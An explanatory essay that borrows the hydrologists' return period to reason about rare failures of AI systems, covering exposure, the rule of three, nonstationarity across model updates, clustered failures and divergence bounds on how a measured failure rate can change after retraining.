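# Return periods for rare AI failures when the system keeps changing

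## What a return period is and what it would mean for an AI system

A return period is the average wait for an event of at least a given severity. Hydrologists use it for floods. If every year carries the same probability p that a river will reach some level, the return period of that level, in years, is

T = 1/p

The "100-year flood" is the flood that has a 1 percent chance of being equaled or exceeded in any one year. According to the US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US government chose that level in the 1960s as the basis of its flood insurance program, as a compromise between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. Hydrologists use the highest flow recorded at a river gauge in each year to estimate how likely a given flow is.

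AI developers have a similar problem. They test a model on perhaps a few thousand requests before release, and then the public sends it millions or billions. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can still appear in use, and people want to know how often. When they call a failure "one-in-a-million", they are using the hydrologists' idea and its assumptions.

### An average wait, not a timetable

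A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, including the year after one has happened. The usual mistake is to think that it comes once a century. The hydrologist Robert Mace complains in *What's a 100-year flood* (2021) that many people who have just lived through one believe they are safe for the next 99 years.

If p is constant, the chance that the first flood arrives in year x is p(1 − p)^(x−1), because x − 1 years without a flood must come first. The mean wait is 1/p years, but the distribution is very lopsided. For a 100-year flood, half of all waits are shorter than about 69 years, and some run to several centuries. On the Embarras River in Illinois, where the 10-year flood is about 31,100 cubic feet per second, USGS found gaps of 4 to 28 years between such floods in a 98-year record, with an average of about 10.

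For most decisions the more useful number is the chance of at least one event over some stretch of trials. The chance of escaping once is 1 − p, the chance of escaping n times running is (1 − p)^n, and so

P(at least one event in n trials) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26 percent chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, since 1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26. Over a century the chance is 63 percent, so more than a third of centuries pass without a "100-year flood".

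If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query and receives a million queries, the expected number of failures is np = 1, but the chance of at least one is again 63 percent. There is a 37 percent chance of none, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a footnote and replaces 1 − (1 − p)^n with np, which gives 1. This approximation works when np is small. Over 10,000 queries, for example, both formulas give 1 percent. At np = 1 it gives the expected count, and anyone who reads that as a probability will think a failure is certain.

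### Trial, event, threshold, exposure

In a flood record the trial is a year, but for a language model the choice is less obvious. A trial could be one response, one conversation, or one agent run, in which the model carries out a task through many actions. The model writes by sampling one likely piece of text after another, so its answer to the same request can vary.

The failure rate depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's published report on its Claude 2 model, which counted 4 bad cases among 328 test prompts, or one in 82. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number of bad responses. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but it can't be calculated from the report. Kaur also warns that a human expert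 who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial.

A return period also depends on what counts as an event. A hydrologist defines the event by choosing a threshold for a river's flow, but deciding whether a model's answer is a failure takes judgment, which developers mostly leave to another program. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight such automated judges from the literature on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from the model Llama 3, one judge classified 1.9 percent as harmful and another 7.7 percent, which correspond to return periods of 53 and 13 attempts.

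Part of the spread comes from judges' errors, and part comes from differences in the severity threshold, in the hydrologist's sense. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted every score of 3 or more as a failure, the failure rate was 4.6 percent; when they counted only 5s, it was 1.3 percent. A higher threshold should give a lower rate, just as a 500-year flood is higher and rarer than a 100-year flood. But quoting the rate without the threshold is a problem, and 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers in the same study did not define harm at all.

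Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran the same exercise on 9,000 outputs from each of two models. For GPT-OSS-20B, counting only harmful answers gave 1,262 incidents per 100,000 queries. Adding answers that should have been refusals raised the rate to 1,715, and adding gibberish raised it to 7,821. Comparisons between the models also varied, with Gemma, the second model, coming out 4, 11 or 2.5 times worse depending on the definition. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded less often on Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24 against 40 percent) but more often under a ChatGPT judge (64 against 36 percent).

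Exposure is the number of trials. For a river it grows by one a year, but for an AI system it grows with use, so converting a return period from queries to time requires knowing the query rate. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query has a return period of a million queries. That is about once every 2.7 years at a thousand queries a day, and about once every 86 seconds at a billion a day.

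Queries also differ in how dangerous they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own elicitation probability, the probability that this one query produces the unwanted behavior when the model's answer is sampled. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure over n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)···(1 − pₙ)

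This reduces to the flood formula when all the pᵢ are equal. They rarely are, and the few queries with the highest pᵢ usually account for much of the risk.

### A failure rate belongs to three things together

Put these pieces together and the rate of failure per query is

p = Σ D(x) · e(x)

The sum is over all possible requests x. The input distribution D(x) is the share of traffic that request x makes up, and e(x) is the request's elicitation probability, which depends on the model and the judge. A change in the model, the inputs or the judge can change p. Kaur says a harm rate depends on the attack method and the sampling protocol, among other things, and explicitly states that it is not a property of the model.

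A change in inputs can greatly change a model's overall failure rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 questions about drug doses and never on anything else. If one request in 1,000 is about drug doses, the overall rate is one failure in a million requests. If a hospital software company then adopts the model and the share of such questions rises to one in ten, the overall rate becomes one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

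Kaur points out that a system can get a perfect score on a test and still fail nearly every time in deployment, if all the failures lie in a region of requests that the test barely samples. Estimating deployment failures from test results therefore requires some assumption about how the two distributions of requests are related. Kaur also found that prompts in standard harm benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real users' chat requests. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks may more closely resemble what real attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

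### What a clean test record rules out

Tests for a rare failure often find none, but nobody should believe the natural estimate that its rate is zero. The standard way to handle this comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) urged surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications to use it.

If p is the chance of failure on each trial, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. A clean record becomes implausible at the 5 percent level when p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For N above about 30, this limit is very nearly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. This gives the rule of three, which is that after N trials with no failures, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died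 or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The upper limit on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100, depending on the size of the series.

Showing that an AI system rarely fails takes many trials. Kaur calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, could still have a failure rate of 0.57 percent. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59 percent chance of passing that test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure among them raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million. Higher confidence requires more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models a million times on templates of school mathematics problems and, where there were no errors, gave an upper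 limit of 5.3 in a million. That limit comes from a two-sided 99 percent interval; the rule of three would give 3 in a million.

A test with far fewer trials than a failure's return period will probably miss that failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of catching it is just under 10 percent.

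### Independence and stationarity

All of these formulas multiply (1 − p) by itself, and this needs two assumptions.

Independence means that the outcome of one trial does not alter the probabilities in another. Test prompts are often not independent, because their writers produce them from a few templates, and a model that fails on one variant is likely to fail on others from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in groups of m, with correlation ρ within a group, then n prompts carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the rule-of-three limit rises from 0.57 percent to around 2 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers to model the clustering directly. Broadwater, whose method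 also assumes independence, acknowledges that shared servers and rate limits could correlate a model's outputs and make the error bars too narrow. Once a model is in use, the most obvious source of correlation is a trick for getting round its safeguards that one user posts and thousands copy. Correlation of this kind can leave the expected number of failures unchanged while making both long quiet spells and sudden bursts more likely.

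Stationarity is the assumption that the probability distribution behind the events does not change over time. Trials can be independent without being stationary. If someone swaps a die for a loaded one halfway through a game, each throw is still independent of the others, but the throws from the first half can't be used to estimate the odds in the second. A larger sample from before the swap would not fix this. Similarly, three million trials without a failure can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail if it changes the day after the test.

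Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note in a footnote that data from a trial release could narrow the gap between the two, but would not account for shifts over time.

### How a deployed system changes

The owners of a commercial AI system often change it, and its users change too. The main changes affect different parts of the return period calculation.

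| Change | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| New weights (a newly trained model, sometimes under the old name) | Potentially every elicitation probability |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) | Elicitation probabilities, on the trained task and possibly elsewhere |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation) | The text the model receives in every trial |
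| Filters | Which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user |
| Tools, such as web search or email | The situations the model meets, and the harm a failure can do |
| Users and applications | The input distribution |
| Volume | Exposure; p itself can stay the same |

Williams and colleagues add world events and the seasons to the causes of shifting use. A new judge would also change the measured rate, even if the system stayed the same.

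Some of these changes are gradual and others are sudden. A town that spreads across a river basin changes the runoff over decades, while a dam changes the flow as soon as it starts holding back water. USGS's *100 year flood* explains that building over farmland and forest increases small, frequent floods much more than large, rare ones, because by the time a large flood comes the soil is soaked and sheds water much as pavement does. An update to an AI system could likewise affect common failures much more than rare ones, so a developer who sees everyday failures halve can't conclude that the one-in-a-million failure halved too.

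For an AI system, the typical trend is a gradual change in the mix of users, and the typical step is the release of a new model. Williams and colleagues studied ChatGPT traffic from successive models in the GPT-5 series and found that, for the median kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. For the kinds that varied most, the rate varied more between models. They caution that OpenAI also updated system prompts during the life of these models, so some of the apparent drift may be a series of small steps.

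The difference matters because a statistician can fit a trend to the record and extend it, whereas a step may leave no sign in the record beforehand. Hydrologists have redefined the return period for changing probabilities and have argued at length over when to stop assuming stationarity. The same problem arises much faster for AI developers. If they measure a failure rate with one model, one set of inputs and one judge, how far can they still use it to predict failures after the system changes?

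## How a return period is defined when the probability changes over time

If a flood has the same 1 percent chance of happening every year, the average wait for one is 100 years, the expected number in 100 years is one, and the height that defines a "100-year flood" stays the same from year to year. When the probability changes, these statements are no longer equivalent, and hydrologists disagree about which of them, if any, should still define the "return period".

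Suppose a river has a 1 percent chance of topping a town's 5-metre flood wall this year, and the chance grows by 5 percent a year as the climate gets wetter. In year t the probability is

p_t = 0.01 × 1.05^(t−1)

By year 30 the annual probability has reached 4.1 percent. If we calculate the return period each year as 1/p_t, it falls from 100 years to 24. Each of these figures would be correct if the river stayed as it was in that year, but the river keeps changing.

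### Average waits and expected counts

Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, keep the idea of an average wait. The chance that the first flood comes in year x is now

f(x) = p_x · (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)···(1 − p_(x−1))

The return period is the mean of this distribution, also called the expected waiting time:

T = Σ x · f(x) = 1 + Σ (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)···(1 − p_x)

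Both sums run over all x from 1 upward. The second form adds up, for each year, the chance that no flood has come yet. With a constant p it gives 1/p. With the growing probability it gives 31 years, so a wall built for the 100-year flood will on average hold for less than a third of that time. The result also depends on the starting date, and a family that moves in after ten years without a flood has an expected wait of 24 years.

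Parey, Malek and colleagues (2007), who studied very high temperatures in France in *Trends and climate evolution*, counted events instead. Their return period is the number of years m in which the expected number of events is one:

p_1 + p_2 + ··· + p_m = 1

In the flood example, m is 37 years. *Return periods and return levels under climate change* (Cooley, 2013) compares this definition with the expected waiting time. The two are equal when p is constant, because a few very long waits raise the average to 100 years. A growing probability makes those long waits rarer. The chance of lasting 60 years without a flood is 55 percent at a constant 1 percent a year but only 2 percent in the example, so the average wait falls further than m does.

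### How high to build

An engineer deciding how high to build needs a distribution of flood heights. Suppose floods become ten times rarer with each extra metre of height.

TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* describes the effective return level, which is the height that the river has a fixed probability p of exceeding in year t. Statisticians usually fit yearly maxima with the generalized extreme value distribution, for which the formula is

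z_p(t) = μ(t) + [σ(t)/ξ(t)] · { [−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ(t)) − 1 }

Here μ sets the location of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ the heaviness of its upper tail, and any of them may change over time. In the example, the "100-year flood" starts at 5 metres and rises by about 2 centimetres a year, to 5.61 metres in year 30. The level can also depend on a physical variable instead of time, but the expected waiting time can't. For an AI system, that variable might be the share of traffic from one application.

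An effective return level describes one year, but a wall has to last for decades. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, therefore begin with a period and an acceptable chance of failure. The design life level is the height that the largest flood of the whole period has only that chance of exceeding. If p_t(z) is the probability of exceeding height z in year t, and years are independent, the level for n years and a 5 percent chance is the z for which

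(1 − p_1(z))(1 − p_2(z))···(1 − p_n(z)) = 0.95

For 30 years this gives a wall height of 6.11 metres. Without the growth in probability it would be 5.77 metres, so the growth adds about a third of a metre.

These levels need a fine scale of severity, such as flood height in metres. An AI judge that scores harm in whole numbers from 1 to 5 offers only a few possible thresholds, so a developer can't ask for a model built to level 3.7.

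### Risk over a stated horizon

The simplest option is to fix both the height and the period and give the chance of at least one event:

R(n) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)···(1 − p_n)

This is the mortgage calculation from the previous section, except that the probability may differ each year. For the 5-metre wall over 30 years, the trend raises the risk of at least one flood from 26 percent to 49 percent, and the expected number of floods from 0.30 to 0.66.

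The table adds a river whose probability falls by 5 percent a year, which is closer to what an AI developer hopes for.

| Quantity | Constant 1% | Growing 5% a year | Falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected waiting time | 100 years | 31 years | Infinite |
| Period with one expected flood | 100 years | 37 years | None |
| Effective 100-year level in year 30 | 5.00 m | 5.61 m | 4.35 m |
| 30-year design life level, 5% chance | 5.77 m | 6.11 m | 5.49 m |
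| 30-year risk at 5 m | 26% | 49% | 15% |

If the yearly probability of a flood starts at 1 percent and falls by 5 percent every year forever, the probabilities for all years add up to only 0.20. The expected number of floods therefore never reaches one, and there is an 82 percent chance that no flood ever comes. The average wait is infinite because it includes the cases where no flood ever comes, even though there is a 15 percent chance of a flood within 30 years.

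### An average that depends on the distant future

A more general weakness of the expected waiting time is that it depends on every future p_t. In the growing example, there is a 51 percent chance that no flood has come by year 30, so the probabilities after year 30 have a large effect on the average. T is 31 years if the probability keeps growing, 36 years if it levels off at 4.1 percent, and 75 years if new defenses upstream return it to 1 percent. The 30-year risk is 49 percent in all three cases.

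Even someone who knew every future probability would have to add up many terms to calculate the return period. For a 200-year event with a very slight upward trend, Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, report that 500 terms give 73 percent of the right answer and 1,000 terms give 97 percent. Those percentages look too low for the parameters they state (direct calculation gives about 93 and over 99 percent), but either way the sum extends centuries past any date for which someone could defend a forecast.

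Calvani and Perona use 1/p_t as a shortcut when the return period changes slowly enough. They set a limit a on how many years the return period may gain or lose per calendar year. With a = 0.05, the strictest limit they tested, the error is about 5 percent. At that limit, a 100-year return period could lose only 5 years in a century. In the flood example, the return period loses nearly 5 years in the first year, and the shortcut gives 100 years where the full sum gives 31. Calvani and Perona also assume the trend is known and gradual, so their method can't be used across the release of a new model.

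### Steps and growing use

Consider an AI system whose developer replaces the model every ten months. Some serious failure has a 1 percent chance of happening in any month under model A, 2 percent under model B and 4 percent under model C. The 30-month risk is

1 − 0.99^10 × 0.98^10 × 0.96^10 = 51 percent

with 0.70 expected failures. That is close to the result for the smooth trend, so over a fixed horizon it hardly matters whether the probability climbs or jumps. The order of the models doesn't matter either, because the factors multiply to the same product.

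The expected waiting time, T, depends on the order in which the models are used. If model C comes last and stays in use forever, T is 36 months. If the order is reversed, so that the safest model comes last and stays in use forever, T is 69 months.

Nor will the last model really stay forever. Suppose the developer replaces C after month 30 with a model D that nobody has built yet:

| Monthly probability under model D | Expected waiting time from the start | 30-month risk |
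|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 months | 51% |
| 4% | 36 months | 51% |
| 0.1% | 515 months | 51% |
| 0 | Infinite | 51% |

A developer who reports an expected waiting time when model A is released is therefore forecasting the failure probability of model D. A hydrologist could extend a trend in the river's record, but the record of models A, B and C doesn't determine the probability for D.

Exposure changes as well. If month t brings n_t queries, each with a failure probability r_t, the risk over the horizon is

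R = 1 − (1 − r_1)^(n_1) (1 − r_2)^(n_2)··· ≈ 1 − exp(−Σ n_t r_t)

Suppose a system handles 10 million queries a month and fails once per billion queries, which again gives a 1 percent chance of failure a month. Use grows by 10 percent a month, and two new models, introduced after ten and twenty months, each halve the failure rate per query. By month 30 the return period in queries has risen from 1 billion to 4 billion, but the return period in months has fallen from 100 to 25 because the system now handles almost 160 million queries a month. The chance of at least one failure over the 30 months is 47 percent, compared with 26 percent if neither the models nor the traffic had changed. The developer could truthfully say that the system has become four times safer per query, even though the public now sees failures four times as often.

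When exposure is the only thing changing, it is enough to count in queries instead of months. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, use a general version of this trick. They treat events as a Poisson process, meaning that events arrive independently at some average rate λ. If the rate changes over time, one can define a new clock,

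τ = (1/λ_0) ∫ λ(s) ds

which runs faster whenever the rate is higher than its starting value λ_0. On this clock the events arrive at a constant rate. A count of queries is such a clock if every query is equally dangerous. If new models also change the danger per query, the clock has to weight each query by its current failure rate, which is the unknown quantity.

### Several causes, and events in clusters

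Dell'Aira and colleagues also treat events with several causes, such as floods from snowmelt and floods from storms. If the causes act independently, their rates add, so the average intervals combine as

1/I = 1/I_1 + 1/I_2

Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure by accident once per 2 million queries and deliberate attackers produce it once per 500,000. The combined interval is 400,000 queries, shorter than either. Recording the two rates separately is useful when a system changes, because a change often affects one cause and leaves the other alone. For example, a filter that stopped every attack would lengthen the interval to 2 million queries, which a developer could not have predicted from the combined rate alone.

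Their main subject is a conversion formula that the hydrologist Walter Langbein published in 1949. It relates the average interval I between events to T, the average wait counted in whole years that contain at least one event:

1/T = 1 − exp(−1/I)

For rare events, T is about half a year longer than I. Dell'Aira and colleagues conclude that the formula relating T and I still holds when the rate changes, provided that both are expected waits from the same starting date. However, their proof covers only very frequent and very rare events, and the formula fails between these extremes when the rate jumps sharply. For example, if the rate is 0.1 a year for one year and then jumps so high that an event follows at once, I is 0.95 years and T is 1.90 years, but the formula gives 1.54 years for T. The error is too small to matter for rare failures.

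Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *Hundred years of return period*, studied floods that have a constant overall yearly probability p and tend to cluster, as in a run of wet years. They proved that the average gap between floods is still 1/p years, however strong the correlation between years. But correlation makes the gaps much more uneven, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The chance of another 10-year flood within ten years of the last is about 65 percent if years are independent, and about 90 percent if the correlation between successive years is 0.99.

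Someone who starts watching at an arbitrary moment has the opposite experience, because that moment probably falls in one of the long gaps. If N is the length of a gap and E denotes an average, the average wait from an arbitrary moment exceeds the average gap by the factor

½ · ( E[N²]/E[N]² + 1/E[N] )

This is 1 for independent events, but in Volpi and colleagues' calculations it reached about 8 for events with a return period near five years and a correlation of 0.99. A tester who starts monitoring an AI system on an ordinary day could likewise go a long time without seeing a failure and conclude that a clustered failure is rarer than it is.

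Does clustering matter for rare events? Dell'Aira and colleagues find that it mostly doesn't. They let the variance of the yearly number of events exceed its mean λ,

V = λ + ψλ²

where ψ measures the clustering. With one event a year on average and ψ = 0.8, T rises from 1.6 to 1.9 years. With one event a century, it rises only from 100.5 to 100.9.

But this result follows from the form of the equation. As λ shrinks, the ψλ² term vanishes faster than λ, which implies that rare events hardly cluster. Volpi and colleagues' main examples have the same feature, and they warn that other distributions could show larger effects. A copied jailbreak, meaning a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, would cause rare failures that cluster heavily. Suppose failures average one per million queries but arrive in short bursts of 1,000. Bursts then come once per billion queries, and the chance of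 seeing any failure in a million queries is about 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent if failures were independent.

In *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) report clustering alongside the design life level instead of merging the two into one risk score. They measure clustering by estimating the extremal index θ, where 1/θ is the average cluster size. For the jailbreak, θ would be 0.001, so a developer would need to prepare for clusters averaging 1,000 similar incidents. The method assumes approximate stationarity within the record, so the developer would have to start a new record after a major change of model.

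### Whether to keep the term

Francesco Serinaldi argued in *Dismissing return periods!* (2015) that hydrologists should state the probability of failure over a design life instead of a return period. People already misread return periods when the probability is constant, and the nonstationary versions add new misreadings. Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, compared the average return period with reliability, the chance (1 − R) of getting through the planning period without an event. They too recommended replacing the return period. Cheng and colleagues likewise object that people mistake the return period for a waiting time when they need the risk over a finite horizon.

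The flood example supports them. A reader who learns that the wall has a return period of 31 years will naturally put T = 31 into the old formula, 1 − (1 − 1/T)^30, and get a 30-year risk of about 63 percent. The real figure is 49 percent. The old formula works only when the probability is constant, so T no longer gives most people the information they want from it.

Volpi and colleagues accept that the probability of failure is often the better measure, but they would keep the term "return period" because engineers know it and find it easier to understand. For clustered events they propose an "equivalent return period", the time over which the probability of failure is the same as it would be over the ordinary return period if events were independent. For a 100-year flood, that probability is 63 percent.

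They designed the equivalent return period for correlated events with a constant probability, and they agree with the statistician Emil Gumbel's 1941 view that forecasts are possible only if the climate and the river basin do not change systematically. The same calculation still works when the probability follows a trend. In the example with the growing probability, the risk reaches 63 percent in year 37, so the equivalent return period is about 37 years. Unlike the expected waiting time, it doesn't depend on what happens after that year. The river with the falling probability has no equivalent return period, because the risk never exceeds 18 percent.

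The case for keeping the term is weaker for AI than for floods. Engineers have used return periods for a century, while AI developers would be introducing a term that the public already misunderstands when it is applied to rivers. An equivalent return period is also just a risk statement that omits its probability, 63 percent. "A 51 percent chance of at least one failure in the next 30 months, at the expected level of use" is longer, but it includes the time period and the amount of use, and people can check it against what happens.

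A developer who states the risk over a horizon instead of a return period still has to estimate p_t. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) warn that the extra uncertainty in a more complicated nonstationary model can defeat the purpose of using one, and this applies to both measures. A short horizon requires less guesswork. If it ends at the next release, the developer has to forecast traffic and estimate the failure rate of a model that is available to test. If the horizon extends past that release, the developer also has to estimate a new model's failure rate from measurements of the old one.

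## How much of an old measurement survives a change to the system

Suppose a developer has shown that a model fails about once per million answers, and then retrains it. Even if the new model gets the same benchmark scores and gives similar answers, its failure rate may be different. Probability theorists have worked out how much the probability of a rare event can change when the underlying distribution changes by a given amount, and their results give little assurance that the old rate still holds. Reliability engineers, who have to approve new versions of software for reactors and aircraft, have worked out how much weight to give an old record when there is also some reason to think the new version is no worse.

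### What a small average change allows

Let P be the probability distribution of one trial with the old system, where a trial consists of a request and the system's answer. Let Q be the corresponding distribution with the new system, and let A be the event of a failure, as decided by the same judge for both systems. The developer knows P(A) and wants to know Q(A).

The standard measure of how far Q lies from P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

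KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the factor by which x has become more probable, and the KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over the new system's outcomes. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

To limit Q(A), lump all the outcomes into two, "A" and "not A". Lumping can't raise the KL divergence. For a given total Q(A), the failures add least to the sum when they all have the same likelihood ratio, Q(A)/P(A), and the same goes for the non-failures. Writing p for P(A) and q for Q(A), this gives

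q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(Q‖P)

The highest possible q is the one that makes the two sides equal. If p is one in a million and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, that q is about 1.6 × 10^-3, or 1,600 times the old rate. The failures then contribute 0.0116 to the sum and everything else contributes −0.0016. A change to the system can reach this limit by multiplying the probability of every failure by nearly 1,600 and making every other outcome 0.16 percent less likely.

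A divergence of 0.01 is small by ordinary standards. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in any event's probability between the two systems to about 7 percentage points. That is a useful guarantee for a failure that used to happen half the time. But for the one-in-a-million failure, the old measurement and the small divergence together give no stronger a guarantee than the rule of three would give after about 1,900 clean tests of the new model, with no knowledge of the old one.

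Lowering the old system's failure rate a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, would only halve the limit on the new rate, to about 0.8 × 10^-3. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million rate at most doubles, the KL divergence would have to be below about 4 × 10^-7 nats.

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) concludes that the standard inequality based on KL divergence is not useful for rare events. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) explains that KL divergence controls only the mean of the log-likelihood ratio, which a few outcomes with enormous ratios hardly affect. Bounding the probability of rare events requires controlling all the moments, meaning the averages of the square, the cube and every higher power as well.

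### Giving more weight to the largest changes

The Rényi divergence does this with an adjustable order α. For α above 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)]^α

As α falls to 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. Raising α gives more weight to the outcomes whose probability grew most, and as α goes to infinity, D_α becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

The bound on Q(A) takes two steps. Write w(x) for the likelihood ratio, so that Q(A) is the sum of P(x) · w(x) over the failures. Hölder's inequality limits the sum of a product by the product of two separate sums, each raised to a power. With the exponents α and α/(α − 1) it gives

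Q(A) ≤ [Σ P(x) · w(x)^α]^(1/α) · P(A)^((α−1)/α)

The sum in brackets is exp[(α − 1) · D_α(Q‖P)], by the definition of D_α. Substituting it in gives

Q(A) ≤ [P(A) · exp(D_α(Q‖P))]^((α−1)/α)

Atar and colleagues derive the same bound in a slightly different notation, in which the divergence is D_α/α.

The table compares what a limit of 0.01 guarantees at different orders when the old rate is one in a million. Hölder's inequality is loose at low orders, so the last column gives the exact maximum, found by grouping outcomes into "A" and "not A" as before.

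| Divergence limited to 0.01 | Hölder bound on Q(A) | Highest Q(A) possible |
|---|---|---|
| KL (α = 1) | 1 (no limit) | 1,600 in a million |
| α = 2 | 1,000 in a million | 100 in a million |
| α = 10 | 4.0 in a million | 3.1 in a million |
| α = 100 | 1.16 in a million | 1.15 in a million |
| α = ∞ | 1.01 in a million | 1.01 in a million |

The exponent (α − 1)/α matters more than the constant. When α = 2, the exponent is one half, so if the old failure is 100 times rarer, the bound on the new one is only 10 times lower. The factor by which the rate might have grown therefore increases without limit as failures get rarer. The exponent reaches 1 only when α is infinite, and then the bound is Q(A) ≤ M · P(A), where M is the largest likelihood ratio. No weaker condition guarantees this bound for every rare event, because any outcomes with a ratio above M together form an event whose probability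 has grown by more than a factor of M.

A developer who cares about one kind of failure, A, only needs to bound the average of w(x) over the old system's failures of that kind, because that average equals Q(A)/P(A). But this still requires information about those failures, which ordinary tests almost never produce.

Suppose a tester estimates the KL divergence by sampling 200 answers from the new model and averaging their log-likelihood ratios. In the worst case above, where failures have become 1,600 times as common, the sample has a 73 percent chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, every ratio is 0.9984, the estimate is slightly below zero, and the two models look identical. Benchmark averages are no better at detecting the change, because only 0.16 percent of the probability has moved. With access to both models' probabilities, the developer can compute the likelihood ratio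 of any text it already has, but it can't check all the texts that neither model has produced yet.

The likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions may have no finite upper bound M. Birrell and colleagues call such a bound "an untenable restriction in many cases" because it forces the new distribution's tail to shrink at least as fast as the old one's. Their example is a model of early battery failures fitted to only 124 batteries. They wanted to know what would happen if very early failures were more common than the fitted curve implied, and assuming a bound on the ratio would have ruled that out.

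The same mathematics applies when the model stays the same and its users change. The probabilities of the answers then cancel, so w(x) is the factor by which a request's share of traffic has changed. In the earlier example of drug-dose questions, the largest ratio was 100, and the failure rate rose by the same factor because all the failures were among those questions.

### Do real updates come anywhere near the worst case?

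These are worst cases. No developer tries to multiply the probability of every failure by 1,600 while leaving everything else alone, and an ordinary update with the same KL divergence might raise the probability of failure far less.

Suppose each answer has a severity score that follows a normal distribution, and a failure is a score more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which happens once in a million answers. If a change to the system raises every score by 0.14 standard deviations, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions is 0.01 and the failure rate doubles. If the change instead increases the standard deviation by 10 percent, the divergence is again 0.01, but failures become eight times as common. A change with the same divergence can make failures 1,600 times as common if it only moves probability from other answers to failures.

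Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues study small, smooth changes of this kind in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2019). The usual limit on how sensitive a probability is to a parameter, the Cramér–Rao bound, grows as 1/√P(A) when applied to the relative change in the probability of a rare event A, and they call it "rather useless". In the severity example, it would allow a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation to raise the one-in-a-million rate by about 1,000 percent. Their own method gives a limit of 5.3 percent, and the true increase is about 5 percent. However, their limit holds only if the new system belongs to the same smooth family as the old one. Retraining changes billions of weights at once, so it may not meet this condition.

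In distributionally robust estimation, statisticians calculate the worst result over all distributions within some distance of the measured one. Several of them agree that standard distances are too pessimistic, so they add assumptions to tighten the result. In *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) assume that the true likelihood ratio rises wherever a rough estimate of it rises. They tested this on wine ratings, using white wines to set prediction intervals for red ones that were meant to cover the true rating 90 percent of the time. Uncorrected intervals covered too few ratings, and worst-case KL intervals were so wide that they covered far too many. With the added assumption, the intervals covered about 90 percent of ratings without becoming much wider.

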